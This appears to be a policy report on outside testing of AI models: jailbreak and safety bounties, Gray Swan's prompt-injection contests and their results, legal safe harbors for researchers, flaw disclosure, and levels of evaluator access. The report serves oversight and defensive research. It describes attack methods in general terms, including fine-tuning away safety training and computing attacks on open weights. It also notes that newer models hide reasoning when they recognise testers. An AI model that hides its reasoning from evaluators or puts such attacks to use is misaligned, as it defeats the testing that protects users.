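A thousand hours without a find is weak evidence. In the 2025 challenge, participants found roughly one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. Suppose people find such jailbreaks at random at that rate, however long they have already been looking. The chance of finding none in T hours is then:

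P = e^(−T/3,700)

A system exactly as weak as the one in the 2025 challenge would have a 76% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour bounty without anyone finding a flaw. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 11,000 hours of testing. Skilled testers might need fewer hours, but no number of hours can prove that a system has no flaws.

UK AISI's progress toward a universal jailbreak suggests that a government tester can sometimes get further than a bounty. But at the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Without knowing how many hours UK AISI spent or what it could see, nobody can tell whether its staff were more skilled than the bounty participants or just had more time or information.

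### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's bounties on dangerous biology also ask for a universal jailbreak:

- OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for a user, and had ten questions on biology and chemistry.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several.
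- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the last of these into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement did not say how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds or what they had found, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's biology safeguards withstood the attacks.

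The public safety bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 excludes jailbreaks but covers other problems, including agents that attackers can trick into leaking a user's private information. Its top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Reports of conventional security flaws can earn far more than reports to the safety programme. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI had more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings. An exceptional discovery can now earn a base payment of $100,000, and bonuses for loyalty and for a high-quality report can raise the total to $172,000, about 23 times the top reward in the safety programme. Researchers with skills in both areas therefore have a clear financial reason to look for conventional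 flaws.

### Contests in which governments use a crowd

The best-known early contest took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where attendees tried to make chatbots misbehave. Governments soon ran their own contests. In late 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online exercise in which any US resident could attack three language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes this exercise and a Singaporean challenge that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A small government office would struggle to assemble so many native speakers.

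The first of two much larger contests ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a website belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in simulated settings such as healthcare and finance. They did not know which model they were attacking, and some models were unreleased. An AI system judged each submission first, and government experts were available to settle appeals.

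A second contest in late 2025 concentrated on prompt injection. To win, participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most cases, also leave the user unaware of it. The figures below come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
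|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding computing and staff costs. No government office could hire 2,000 people for a month at that price. In the first contest, participants got every model to break every kind of rule they targeted, so the sponsors quickly learned that none of the agents was secure.

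The contests are less good at measuring how secure each model is. In the second one, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Participants also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would. The ranking still seems fairly reliable, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and the order changed little during the contest. But a low attack success rate can be misleading, since even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final analysis.

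Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end. If participants had been running out of flaws to find, the success rate would have fallen. The contest ended because its time was up, and more weeks would probably have produced thousands more successes.

The organisers gave the full set of attacks to UK AISI and the US centre. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Withholding the other attacks protects users of systems that are still vulnerable, but it also means that most of the evidence from this public contest stays with governments and AI companies.

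Gray Swan has repeated the prompt-injection contest several times in 2026, with UK AISI and the US centre as partners, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October it began its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that participants could use AI agents if a person directed each one. Anyone who ignored an agent's misbehaviour risked a ban.

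The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a government tester would have been unlikely to recruit. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, which took mostly persistence and verbal skill. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to stop its community from shrinking.

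### Fifty testers or one

Supporters of open testing often repeat a saying from open-source software, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a model has a flaw, and each of n testers independently has a chance p of finding it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 testers each have an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The group is much more likely to find the flaw than a single tester inside the company or government who has a 60% chance.

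Now suppose that public users cannot see 40% of flaws, perhaps because those flaws appear only in an unreleased version or in the company's internal systems. The crowd's chance falls to 0.6 × 92%, or about 55%, which is slightly worse than the single tester's. Adding more people could not raise it above 60%.

The formula also assumes that the testers work independently. If the 50 people copy from a few popular guides and use only ten different approaches between them, they count as about ten independent testers.

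| Who is looking | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 50 independent testers, all flaws visible | 92% |
| 50 independent testers, 40% of flaws hidden | 55% |
| 50 testers with ten approaches, all flaws visible | 40% |
| 50 testers with ten approaches, 40% of flaws hidden | 24% |
| One well-placed tester | 60% |
| One well-placed tester and 50 independent ones, 40% of flaws hidden | 82% |

These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the well-placed tester has three days and a 30% chance, the independent crowd does better even with 40% of the flaws hidden. The last row is the most useful for policy. A crowd and a well-placed tester together do much better than either alone, because the crowd catches most of the visible flaws the tester misses, and only the tester can find the hidden ones.

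### Evidence from software bounties

Research on ordinary software gives some support to the many-eyes argument. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.1, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries.

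Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each person brings particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those are suited to finding, and then struggles to find more. They therefore advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of concentrating on those who have already done well.

The extra researchers may not have caused the extra discoveries, because a large, complicated product has more bugs and may also attract more people. The data also come from rewards, so they probably leave out everyone who searched and found nothing, which would make a crowd look more productive than it is.

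AI contests provide mixed evidence on independence. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Each of the next three groups of similar attacks also came from a single person. The large crowd was useful because it happened to include those four people, but its thousands of successes did not represent thousands of separate flaws. Zorz makes the same point about companies that judge a red team by how many findings it reports.

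The software study also found that most programmes had a burst of reports in the first few weeks, after which the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first. Later bugs paid more on average, but the chance of finding another one fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers had good reason to move to a newer programme.

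OpenAI's new bonuses include a loyalty scheme, which gives researchers a reason to stay, and short campaigns for newly launched features, which encourage another rush for easy finds. Neither does much to reward slow work with an uncertain result. A researcher who spends three months checking whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored, and finds that it does not, has produced useful evidence but has nothing to submit.

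## Legal protection for researchers and the reporting of flaws

People who join a bounty or a contest have the company's permission to attack its model, but many academics, journalists and artists test models without asking anyone. This often breaks the company's rules, and under US law they could be sued or even prosecuted. A safe harbor is a promise or a law that protects such researchers if they act in good faith. Distributed testing depends on these uninvited testers more than government testing does, because they choose their own questions and no company has screened them.

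### What an uninvited researcher risks

Suppose a linguist suspects that a chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Welsh than in English. She opens a paid account and writes 2,000 Welsh prompts asking for things the chatbot should refuse, such as malware and hate speech.

The researcher's first problem is her contract with the company. She accepted its terms of service when she opened her account, and the terms of most large AI companies forbid attempts to get past the safeguards. The company can close her account or sue her for breach. It would probably win little money over a few thousand prompts, but she may not be able to afford a lawyer to defend the case.

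An account ban is much more likely than legal action. The company's filters may flag a researcher's prompts and lock her out the same afternoon, without a reason or a way to appeal. She would also lose the account for all her other research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, had reported that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning about legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

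The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, lets a company sue anyone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Many violations are also crimes. The linguist used her own password, which helps her. So does the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people do not break this law merely by having a bad reason for looking at information they are entitled to see. But that case involved a police database, not someone getting around a model's refusals. Her position would also be weaker if she opened a second account after a ban, because the company would already have told her to stay out.

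Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. A company could argue that its model's safeguards count as such technology and that a researcher who jailbreaks the model bypasses them. Deliberate violations for commercial gain can be criminal.

Some tests carry criminal risks that no company can waive. In some places, a researcher testing whether an image generator would produce sexual images of children could commit a crime just by making the request.

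It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied largely on informal conversations with each other and their peers, and acknowledged that this left out people who had never started such research. They described researchers who chose milder topics than they wanted to, or who shared a finding only with close friends. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, added that some researchers fear for their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

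One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated failed attempts got the team's account suspended. The team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble. Suspensions have stopped some work, but much jailbreak research has gone ahead in breach of the terms of service.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked for a wider exemption covering other harmful outputs too. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it.

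The Office refused, but its reasons were mostly good news for researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that the research was valuable, probably did not infringe copyright, and probably did not fall under section 1201 in the first place. For the linguist, its reasoning works out as follows:

| What she does | The Office's view |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Outside section 1201, because she logs in with valid details |
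| Spaces out her requests to stay under a usage limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to bypassing it |
| Writes a jailbreak prompt | Probably outside, because the system seems to process it like any other prompt |
| Gives the model extra training that weakens its safeguards | Probably outside, partly because harmless training can weaken them too |
| Hacks the login system | Section 1201 could apply |

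The Copyright Office found only that this conduct falls outside the law on circumvention, and added that it was not approving any of it. The company could still ban the researcher or sue her for breach of contract. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the clarification, which the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked for. A court could still read the statute differently, and the Office stressed that the evidence before it was limited.

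The central dispute was over what impeded research. Supporters of an exemption blamed fear of section 1201. The Office replied that companies stop researchers by controlling their own platforms, and that an exemption would not reopen closed accounts. It quoted Longpre and colleagues' admission that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. It also found no specific example of a project dropped because of section 1201, and worried that an exemption would wrongly suggest that similar research not covered by it was illegal.

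The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but still supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 would apply if a researcher used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model and trains it to keep secret. It also noted that breaching a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. A researcher might accept the risk of a ban but not of a federal claim, so an exemption could help even if the contract still applied.

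On bans, the Office was surely right. The linguist could have won every point about copyright and still had no way to log in.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that officials reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intend to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for security research, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or expanded exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

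### Why the Justice Department's policy fits AI poorly

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

If the linguist found a prompt that made the chatbot reveal another customer's conversations, she would fit this description well. But she might instead find that the chatbot gives worse mortgage advice to people with Welsh surnames. The chatbot may then be discriminating against thousands of people, but a prosecutor could reasonably say that it has no security flaw, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. Research on misinformation has the same difficulty, since a model that writes a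 convincing false news story is working as its software allows.

A generous reading of the wording might solve this problem, but the Copyright Office declined to read similar words that way in the existing copyright exemption for security research. The telecommunications agency had asked it to treat biased or discriminatory output as a security flaw. The Office refused partly because nobody had petitioned for that change and partly because the exemption requires researchers to own the device or have its operator's permission, neither of which is true of the linguist.

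The policy also guides only federal prosecutors. It does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that protection from prosecution may have to be written into a statute before researchers can count on it. The department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness, but researchers cannot rely on that letter in court.

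### The 2024 proposal: no lawsuits, and no bans without review

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments, and an open letter in support drew more than 350 signatures. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

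Under the technical commitment, which concerns accounts, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only systems covered by the rules, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If the linguist came across someone's private data, she would have to stop, report it at once, and delete her copies.

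The hard part is telling a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do it:

- Universities or non-profits could approve researchers and give them access through the institution's own account with the company. The institution would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary of this kind for research on Meta's social media data.
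- Researchers could register their plans in advance, with their affiliation, topics and dates. When a filter flagged an account, staff would look for a matching plan before banning it. A researcher who lost the account anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

A registered plan would identify the linguist's 2,000 Welsh requests for malware as research. But both methods favour people backed by a recognised institution. Southen, an independent artist, and the Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's early contests might not have qualified. Companies could also leave their harshest critics off the list of approved institutions, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged. A scheme that admitted only large universities would protect useful research but lose some of the variety that makes distributed testing attractive.

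### What companies have promised

The 2024 paper compared seven companies' policies. All had rules on acceptable use, but few offered much protection to people who tested those rules.

| Company | Legal protection | Reasons given for blocks or bans | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with good faith judged by the company | No | No |
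| Meta | Security research only, with good faith judged by the company | No | No |
| Cohere | None, though its rules allowed stress testing if users reported violations immediately | No | No |
| Google | None | Some | No |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

A formal appeals process offers little protection by itself, since Midjourney had one and also suspended the most researchers. The clause that lets a company decide whether a researcher acted in good faith is also a serious weakness. If the linguist embarrassed the company, the people she had embarrassed would decide whether she deserved protection. Longpre and colleagues called removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

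OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy only after it saw a draft of the paper, which suggests that public pressure can work. But such protection spread slowly, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found in February 2025 that no major developer offered it comprehensively. IBM (2025) issued a safe harbor policy that same month, but the policy defines protected research in almost the same words as the Justice Department and so has the same gap.

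Bounties give clearer permission, but only for the flaws they cover. OpenAI's public safety bounty would not help the linguist, because it excludes jailbreaks.

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made statement that companies can adopt, on 20 January. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises testers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier statement for security research. It is meant to cover fields such as AI safety and the study of unintended behaviour. The two HackerOne statements are separate, according to *Safe Harbor*, so a company that adopted the earlier one can't assume it also protects someone studying a chatbot's biases.

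A shared text saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company, but it protects nobody until a company adopts it. HackerOne sells testing programmes, so it has a commercial interest in wide adoption. A developer also cannot make promises on behalf of its customers. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that the developer of an AI system may welcome research while the businesses that run copies of it do not. If the linguist tested a bank's chatbot, she would need to know the bank's policy as well as the developer's.

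### Laws and codes

Legislators have done less than companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024), a policy memo by three of the proposal's co-authors, pointed out that Congress encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

Europe has moved slightly further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing to the authorities, but developers may do that testing themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules. But the developers set the criteria for admitting those evaluators,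 so the promise may not protect an uninvited tester.

Individual countries can also act. Latvia's defence ministry held a public consultation until 28 August 2026 on adding a safe harbor for researchers to the national cybersecurity law, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A cybersecurity law is a natural place for such a rule, but research on bias could again be left unprotected unless the law defines the covered research broadly.

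### Would a safe harbor shelter misuse?

AI companies ban users to prevent misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware 2,000 times usually has bad intentions, and a safe harbor for researchers might let criminals excuse such requests as research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. A criminal who sold the malware, or who never reported the flaw, would have broken the rules and would not be protected. Anything already illegal would stay illegal. Someone would check whether the person had followed the rules afterwards, when there is evidence of what they did with the answers.

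That reply works well for lawsuits, which always come afterwards, but less well for account bans, which companies use to prevent harm. If a model has already given someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, denying that person legal protection later will not take the instructions back.

Companies also can't easily trust flagged users who say they are researchers, because false claims can outnumber true ones. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If 5% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be researchers, the company receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones, so only about one claim in six is genuine. Advance registration helps a lot, because a criminal would have needed a plausible plan and an institution to vouch for it before the filters caught anything.

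Testing also costs the company money. The Copyright Office said it would have had significant reservations about an exemption for research on other people's servers, partly because heavy use of a model is expensive and could make free or cheap services harder to offer. Limiting the number of protected requests would address most of this concern.

A sensible compromise would vary the protection by topic. Companies could be generous in protecting accounts used for research on bias, misinformation or weak safeguards in Welsh, because protecting the wrong account there does limited damage. For research on biological weapons, they could keep requiring approval in advance, as Anthropic's bounty does. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off needs more evidence, and a company could supply some by publishing how many suspended researchers appeal and how many of them turn out to be genuine.

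### Getting a report to every affected developer

Suppose a linguist finds a Welsh jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots. This is realistic, since one person's attacks in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest worked on nine models. To report it, she has to find five reporting channels and learn five sets of rules, and some companies may never reply. If she joined one company's private bounty, its confidentiality agreement may forbid her to tell the other four.

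Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a three-part remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each company to receive the reports, and a central body that passes each report to every developer the flaw affects.

A standard form would make triage easier. To be useful, the linguist's report would need to give the model's exact version, the prompts, and the share of attempts that worked, and explain what harm could follow. A company's staff could then rerun her test instead of arguing with her about whether the problem exists.

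The disclosure programmes would have to accept more than security flaws, or they would exclude the report about mortgage advice. They would also have to be open to people the company had not invited. A company's duty to report serious incidents to the authorities is a separate matter, since it does not help outsiders get their reports considered.

The central body would change current practice the most, and it would have to protect the people who use it. GitHub already does this on a smaller scale for ordinary software. When a report affects another company, GitHub may pass on the technical details, but only after it has told the researcher and the other company has promised not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. A central body for AI could do the same, so that the linguist could report to one organization without the risk of being sued by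 four more.

A deadline for publishing the flaw would be hard to set. If each of the five companies has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the central body waited for the slowest company, it might never publish, and users would go on relying on safeguards that didn't work. If it published after 90 days regardless, it would probably expose at least one company's users. No deadline is long enough for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

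A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves. The British and US government testers already hold the attacks from Gray Swan's contest and might be well placed to guard such a store, but some researchers would hesitate to send their findings to a state that might use them for espionage. A non-profit would avoid that suspicion, but it would need steady funding, good security, and enough trust from companies that they would read its reports.

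## Access to models: what outsiders and government testers can see

Legal protection would let the linguist keep her account, but she would still see no more of the chatbot than any other customer. She could not switch off its filters, read its unedited reasoning, or ask an engineer why it behaves differently in Welsh. Companies decide who may do these things, and they give some testers far more access than others.

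### What each step of access reveals

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new closed model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. She has only ordinary public access, and the model refuses her question. She learns that the safeguards can block that wording, but not whether the model could help a novice without them. Limits on how many questions a customer may ask can also leave her with too few answers for a reliable score.

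A tester learns more from a version of the model without safeguards. For this version, the developer switches off the filters that screen requests and answers, and supplies a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse. If this model gets a virology question wrong, it more likely lacks the knowledge than is holding it back. The AI Security Institute asks for both the helpful-only model and the one the company plans to release, so that it can judge how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work.

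Fine-tuning, or extra training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompts miss even when a model doesn't refuse requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Testers who can fine-tune a model therefore get a better idea of what a thief could do with a copy of it, or what a customer could do if the company sells fine-tuning.

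Reasoning traces help explain why a model failed, such as whether it misunderstood the question, gave up early, or decided to hold back. Companies can easily share these traces, but the traces are less useful if models stop writing down what matters, as newer models have done when they recognise who is testing them.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Testers who can see these probabilities can learn things the model's text doesn't show, and they need fewer attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, there is a 37% chance that it will never do so in 100 attempts, whereas the probabilities show the 1% immediately.

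Activations are the values a model computes on its way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. She could compare thousands of answers to conservatives and liberals and still miss the cases where it panders. If she found no trace of users' politics in the activations, she would have stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. Methods for reading activations are still imperfect, though, so she might have missed a trace that was there.

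A tester with full access to a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and have a computer search for an attack instead of guessing. These searches often produce apparent gibberish that a person would never think to try. The tester doesn't need her own copy of the weights, because the developer can let her run any program on the model on its own servers without letting her download it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

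Documents and staff can tell an outside evaluator things she could not easily learn from the weights. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Employees know which settings get the best performance out of a model and which tests went badly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to see governance records and how a company divides its computing power, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

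Casper and colleagues mainly argue that queries can prove a flaw exists, by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove that a model has none. This is a strong argument against declaring a model safe after an ordinary test. It is a weaker argument that finding flaws takes more than queries, because contestants using only queries broke every model in Gray Swan's first contest. Deeper access would not give testers certainty either, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

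In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider queries the minimum for any informative audit, partly because the answers show how the system behaves in practice. To find out whether a chatbot gives worse mortgage advice to people with Welsh surnames, for example, a tester should query the product that customers use, including its filters, rather than a helpful-only model.

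### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these kinds of access into three levels, which also cover information and time. Each level in this table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries with safeguards on or off, and reasoning traces | Sensitive topics in the training data, the system prompt, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
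| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, and the safety filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients (the calculations behind automated attacks), and the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes that as long enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the code requires and that leading companies could offer AL2 today.

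In practice, access has often been worse than AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a company would have to grant almost all of that time to meet the European standard.

Extra time and deeper access are each less useful without the other. A tester with five days cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports or build a new test around them. A month of ordinary queries may miss a hidden behaviour that would show up in the model's activations. Deeper access can save some time, though, because a tester who sees the model's word probabilities needs fewer samples.

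### Who has received what

Companies negotiate access separately for each tester and often for each model, so the public record is patchy. This table gives examples of the access each kind of tester has had.

| Tester | Access to the model | Records and staff | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The released product, with safeguards | Whatever the company publishes | No limit after release | Charnock and colleagues |
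| Bounty hunters | Anthropic's most advanced model, with safeguards | A set of forbidden questions | A standing programme | Anthropic |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, plus raw reasoning, but not the weights | OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. At Anthropic, internal data and about fifteen interviews | About eleven weeks for the work at Anthropic | METR, Bot Mutiny |
| UK AISI | Unreleased models, and several versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses and filter scores | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charnock and colleagues |
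| CAISSI | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and the same kind of safeguard access as UK AISI | The same kind of safeguard details as UK AISI | At most 30 days under Executive Order 14409 | NIST, Charnock and colleagues, Federal Register |

Government testers clearly had the best view of the safeguards, which may help explain why UK AISI got further than bounty hunters in attacking Claude Fable 5. METR probably had the best view of a company's internal workings, although Anthropic redacted from METR's report much of what METR had learned.

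Full access to a closed model is very rare for anyone outside the company. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators do get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but mainly when they have close ties to the developer, for example as employees. The two accounts are compatible if people with such ties do not count as external.

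Even if every company treated all testers alike, government testers would still have some advantages, mainly secret information about threats and permission to work in classified settings. No AI company could give METR either of these, though a government could give METR's staff security clearances.

Secure facilities are less exclusive to government testers. UK AISI hires people to attack its own systems, uses code names for companies and tests, and gives each group of staff only the information it needs. METR already takes similar precautions with unreleased models, and a private evaluator with enough money could copy most of the rest.

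Companies chose to grant all the other access in the table. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with the American and British testers that cover its safeguards as well as its models. Any of these companies could give a private evaluator the same filters and helpful-only models.

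### Open weights as an equaliser

From the day a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it has full access to its weights, just as a government tester does. They can fine-tune the model, read its activations and compute attacks on it, and they don't have to show the developer a draft of their findings. They can also keep the same version for years, so another group can repeat the test after the developer has moved to newer models.

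Outsiders can also learn about closed models by studying open ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. If such an attack fails, that is little evidence that the closed model is safe, because it may have weaknesses that the open one lacks.

Open weights do not give a tester everything in the AL3 row. She usually can't see the training data, so she doesn't know what the developer tried to filter out of it. She also has no internal test reports, and the company doesn't have to answer her questions.

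An outsider testing an open model starts after its release. If she finds something dangerous a week later, thousands of people may already have copies. A government tester can find it earlier only if the developer shares the model in advance, and the current US framework reportedly does not cover open models.

Computing power is the other limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so a tester needs at least 13 of them just to load the model. Fine-tuning takes much more memory. A university group may therefore be free to inspect a large open model but able to do little more than query it through someone else's service.

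### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

When an outsider tests a closed model, the developer wants to protect its weights and the tester wants to protect their questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Questions sent to the company's servers may end up in the training data for its next model, and weights sent to the tester may be stolen.

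One solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that its owner cannot look into. The non-profit OpenMined has built software for such tests, called PySyft. A test with it works as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents a computer with suitable chips.
2. The chip has a secret key that its manufacturer built in. It uses the key to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software the enclave is running. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
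3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads her questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them only in protected memory, which the cloud company cannot read.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but the software checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
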